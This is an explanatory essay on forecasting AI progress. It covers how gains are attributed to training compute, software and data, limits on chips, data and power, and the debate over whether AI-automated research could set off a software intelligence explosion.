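The last forecast in the table comes from *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (Marcus, 2024), which added that the approach would not disappear completely. Two years later, language models were solving open problems by the hundred. Marcus's 2022 warning about scaling was more accurate. Scores on Epoch AI's index rose much faster once reasoning models appeared, so larger pretraining runs alone would probably have given slower progress. The reinforcement learning that helped speed up progress gets its rewards from answer checkers and test suites, which are symbolic programs. Marcus could fairly count that in his favour, although the training improved the network rather than those programs.

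His opponents' boldest forecast also failed. In 2015 LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio called for new methods to replace the rule-based manipulation of symbols with operations on large vectors (long lists of numbers). Today's models do use large vectors, but one of the most useful things they do is write programs for a conventional interpreter to run. In 2022 LeCun and Browning wrote that everyone in deep learning agreed symbol manipulation was necessary for human-like AI.

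When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed its members in 2025, the vast majority said that neural networks alone would not be enough to match or surpass human intelligence, according to Scientific American. That forecast is still open. If a network that writes and runs its own Python code one day reaches that level, the members will still have to decide whether it counts as a neural network alone.

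## What forecasts assume about the sources of progress

People who make numerical forecasts of AI mostly set aside the dispute over hybrids. They estimate how fast each source of progress has grown, decide whether that growth will continue, and multiply the rates. How credit is divided among the sources matters most when one stops growing, because that may slow another.

### From growth rates to a projection

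Forecasters usually project effective compute, the product of training compute and software gains. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models grows 5-fold a year. For software, meaning methods and data together, take a gain of 3 times a year, close to Ho and colleagues' central estimate. Effective compute then grows

5 × 3 = 15 times a year

or 3,375 times in three years. If some level of ability needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, the wait is ln 1,000 / ln 15, or about 2.6 years.

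If training compute stopped growing, perhaps because of a chip shortage or a treaty, the effect on software progress would depend on whether the software gain varies with scale. If the gain is the same at every scale, it would continue at a factor of 3 a year. If it is scale-dependent, part of it came from running known methods with more compute, and that part would stop. For example, if three quarters of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from growing compute, the remaining gain would be only 3^(1/4), or a factor of about 1.3 a year.

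| Assumption | Growth per year | Growth in three years | Wait for a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and software both grow | 15 | 3,375 | 2.6 years |
| Compute fixed, software gain independent of scale | 3 | 27 | 6.3 years |
| Compute fixed, half of the gain scale-dependent | 1.7 | 5.2 | 13 years |
| Compute fixed, three quarters scale-dependent | 1.3 | 2.3 | 25 years |

Forethought used an early version of Gundlach and colleagues' results to estimate software gains between 2017 and 2025. It estimates a gain of 21,400 times with compute growing as it did, and 155 times with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Holding compute fixed raises the doubling time from about 7 months to about 13, which matches the third row. But nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the move from LSTMs to Transformers, so progress at fixed compute would be much slower without another change of that size.

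While compute keeps growing, misattributing progress does little harm to a forecast. The total is still 15 times a year whether the factor of 3 came from new ideas or from old ideas at larger scale. The mistake matters only when a forecaster changes one rate but not the other.

Before these measurements existed, forecasters surveyed researchers for their opinions. Starting in 2016, the research group AI Impacts asked researchers to imagine that the previous decade had had only half as much of one input, and to estimate how much less progress there would have been. The inputs were researcher effort, the fall in computing costs, work on training datasets, funding, and progress in algorithms. For computing, the 2016 question supposed that costs had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20, which is about half as far on a logarithmic scale. Respondents generally thought that halving any one of the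 five would have substantially reduced progress. Because the inputs contribute jointly, the estimated reductions need not add up to 100%.

### Limits on compute, data and run time

If AI progress comes mainly from compute, then chips, electricity and money determine how fast it goes. Epoch AI's figures suggest that the current pace will be hard to sustain. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about 6-fold in 2023, while training compute grows 5-fold a year. If both trends continue, and training runs don't get longer or use their chips more efficiently, the largest runs' share of the world's AI chips must double every year.

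The largest data centres are also expected to grow more slowly than the trend in training compute. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028, which is 2.5 times as much in 14 months. The training trend implies more than sixfold growth over the same period, so to keep up, a company would have to link several sites or train for longer. Today's largest sites use nearly a gigawatt, roughly the consumption of a million American homes, and a gigawatt site takes about two years to build. If training costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, a run that costs $1 billion now would be followed in three years by one that costs $43 billion.

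Epoch AI nevertheless expects the trends to continue through 2030. If training compute grew only as fast as chip sales, at 2.5-fold a year, the growth projected above would fall from 15-fold a year to 7.5-fold, or somewhat less if part of the software gain depends on scale.

If data is the main source of progress, a chip shortage would slow AI less, and the supply of useful text and practice problems would matter more. Under Chinchilla's rule, a 5-fold increase in compute each year calls for about √5, or 2.2, times as much text each year. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that there were roughly 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people. Llama 3 had already used 15 trillion, a twentieth of that, and training sets growing from there at 2.2 times a year would reach the full 300 trillion in less than four years.

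Developers can add synthetic text and buy or build training environments, which are practice tasks with software that checks the result. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, including environments. Nobody has a good measure of how much progress a billion dollars of environments buys. Anson Ho, who writes the newsletter, said in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thought better data was the more likely explanation. The 5-fold growth trend is an average since 2020, so growth could have been slower in some years.

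If progress comes mainly from run-time compute, new abilities may arrive when forecast but cost more than most people will pay. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives the average cost per task in its index, which combines scores from many tests.

| Model | Index score | Output tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 27,000 | $3.26 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 62,000 | $1.99 at a launch discount, $3.98 without it |
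| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52 | – | about $0.74 |

GPT-6 Astra scores one point more than GPT-6.1 Sol but costs over four times as much per task. Token counts are a poor guide to cost. In the table, Gemini writes more than twice as many tokens as Astra but costs less at the discounted price. Chip performance per dollar is rising 49% a year. At that rate, an answer that needs ten times the computing would take almost six years to return to its old price, unless better software made the model cheaper to run.

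### Whether automated research would need more chips

The attribution matters most in the debate over a software intelligence explosion. In this scenario, AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software. Better software lets the same chips run more or cleverer AI researchers, who improve the software again, with no need for new factories. Whether this runs away depends on a number usually called r:

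r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Doubling the research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, efficiency more than doubles, so each round of research makes a larger one possible. If r is below 1, each round adds less than the one before, and the process gradually stops.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that research inputs have doubled every year. An estimate of r then depends on the measured software gain and on how much of it to take away because it came from growing compute:

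| Measured software gain per year | None from growing compute | Half | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

Many estimates of r assume that software efficiency grows by a factor of 3 a year, a figure from Ho's 2024 paper. Ho's best guess is now a factor of 10 once he includes post-training, with an 80% range from 2 to 50, and that makes an explosion look likelier. But the models behind those estimates leave out training compute as a source of software progress. If methods pay off mainly at larger scale, researchers with a fixed stock of chips will find it hard to keep efficiency rising, a problem Ho calls a compute bottleneck.

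Some methods avoid this problem because they help at every model size. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives layer normalization as an example and contrasts it with multi-query attention, which saves memory and helps mostly in large models. Automated researchers might find many more methods that help at every size. Ho doubts this because people would probably have found them already, though he accepts that better training environments might offer another way to avoid the problem. He leans against expecting an intelligence explosion and puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software gain within one year at about 15%.

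Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that scale-dependence lowers r but thinks the correction is small. A very old baseline inflates the measured gain, but Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, guesses that companies compare each model with their own recent methods. His example uses invented numbers:

1. A company trains its 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its 2026 model, which has better methods, with 3 × 10²⁵.
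2. It calculates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model. It reports a gain of 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3.
3. To imitate a world with fixed chips, it should instead train the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5.

The logarithm of 2.5 is about three quarters of the logarithm of 3.3, so r falls by about a quarter. An estimate of 1.6 would become 1.2, still above the threshold. If measurements were three months apart, compute would grow only about 1.5-fold between them, and the correction would be even smaller.

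The argument is sound for a company that measures progress this way, but Davidson doesn't know whether any of them does. He asks the companies to publish the two calculations. Even frequent measurement doesn't remove another difficulty, which is that researchers whose compute stayed fixed might use up the ideas that work at that scale. Forethought's earlier notes suggest that more compute makes new methods not only more valuable but also easier to discover, because a good idea stands out more clearly in a large experiment. The notes add that this could also favour an explosion later, if a world with far larger computers has many more ideas left to find.

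Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical. He calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He argues that ideas get harder to find, and that companies have needed exponentially more resources, and perhaps better AI, to maintain the pace of progress. He still expects AI to progress extremely fast compared with other technologies, and says he could be wrong.

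Scale-dependence alone doesn't explain the difference between Davidson's position and Naam's. A loop that needs to be 5 times stronger corresponds to an r of about 0.2, which is lower than any figure in the table above. If research inputs had quadrupled every year instead of doubling, every figure in the table would halve, and the lowest would reach 0.2. So Davidson and Naam probably also disagree about how much research inputs have grown in recent years, which is another number outsiders have to guess because only the companies know it.

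*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds that growth also depends on how long each cycle of the loop takes, a constraint that estimates of r can hide. Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the cycle time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each generation still needs a three-month training run, there can be only four generations a year, however good the researchers are, though progress could still be faster than exponential.

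### Reports from inside the companies

Naam wrote in September 2026 that he saw no sign of acceleration. METR's November study found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The study is evidence against Naam's observation, but less clearly against his calculation, because pace can double once even when r is well below 1.

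Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. She also thinks Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its safety policy. That threshold applies when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Whether the speed-up compounds depends on whether r exceeds 1, which a few months of faster progress can't establish.

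Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), however, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind. It says that some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved.

On 29 November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities and faster releases. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains the term as AI systems helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve their successors. That is a much looser standard than end-to-end acceleration. A laboratory can get a lot of help with debugging and still take as long to produce a better model, if the slow steps are deciding what to try and waiting for experiments to finish. The situation may also have changed in the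 weeks between the two statements.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, describes the same limit in his interview with Patel. He says a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher 100 times more productive, because the work gets held up wherever the model's judgement is weaker. Counts of code or experiments can therefore rise steeply without a similar rise in progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks both counts, along with a version of Epoch's capabilities index, which is closer to what a forecaster needs.

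### Forecasts that change most if the attribution is wrong

Forecasts for a world with limited compute depend most on what they assume about the sources of progress. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, and cites a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given ability. If that fall continued under the cap, then after five years a permitted run would match a 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP run using the original methods, and the treaty would also need to restrict research. If three quarters of the fall, measured on a log scale, depends on growing compute, the equivalent is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Forethought concludes that a cap would work better than its supporters expect. By the same reasoning, a plan that lets compute grow while holding back algorithms would work worse, because large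 experiments would make the missing methods obvious.

The chance of a software intelligence explosion is nearly as sensitive, since modest changes in the attribution move r across 1. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) notes that AI companies hold the data needed to settle it. Forecasts of when a small laboratory could train today's best model also depend heavily on progress at fixed compute. A laboratory with a thousandth of the compute would wait 6 or 25 years, depending on the row of the first table, although distillation from a larger model could shorten the wait greatly.

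Long-range forecasts shift less, but still significantly. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" forecast estimated when companies could afford the training compute for transformative AI, and its original median was about 2050. Epoch AI cites the writer Scott Alexander's view that this was perhaps more than a decade too late because Cotra had underestimated software progress. Her more recent estimates are probably in the 2030s.

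Forecasts for the next year or so depend least on the sources of progress. Extending METR's time horizons or Epoch's index requires only the assumption that the inputs will keep growing together. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) doubts that safety discussions should centre on an explosion. He had already written in his introduction to Naam's essay that, even without one, AI would soon probably be strongly superhuman in most or all respects.
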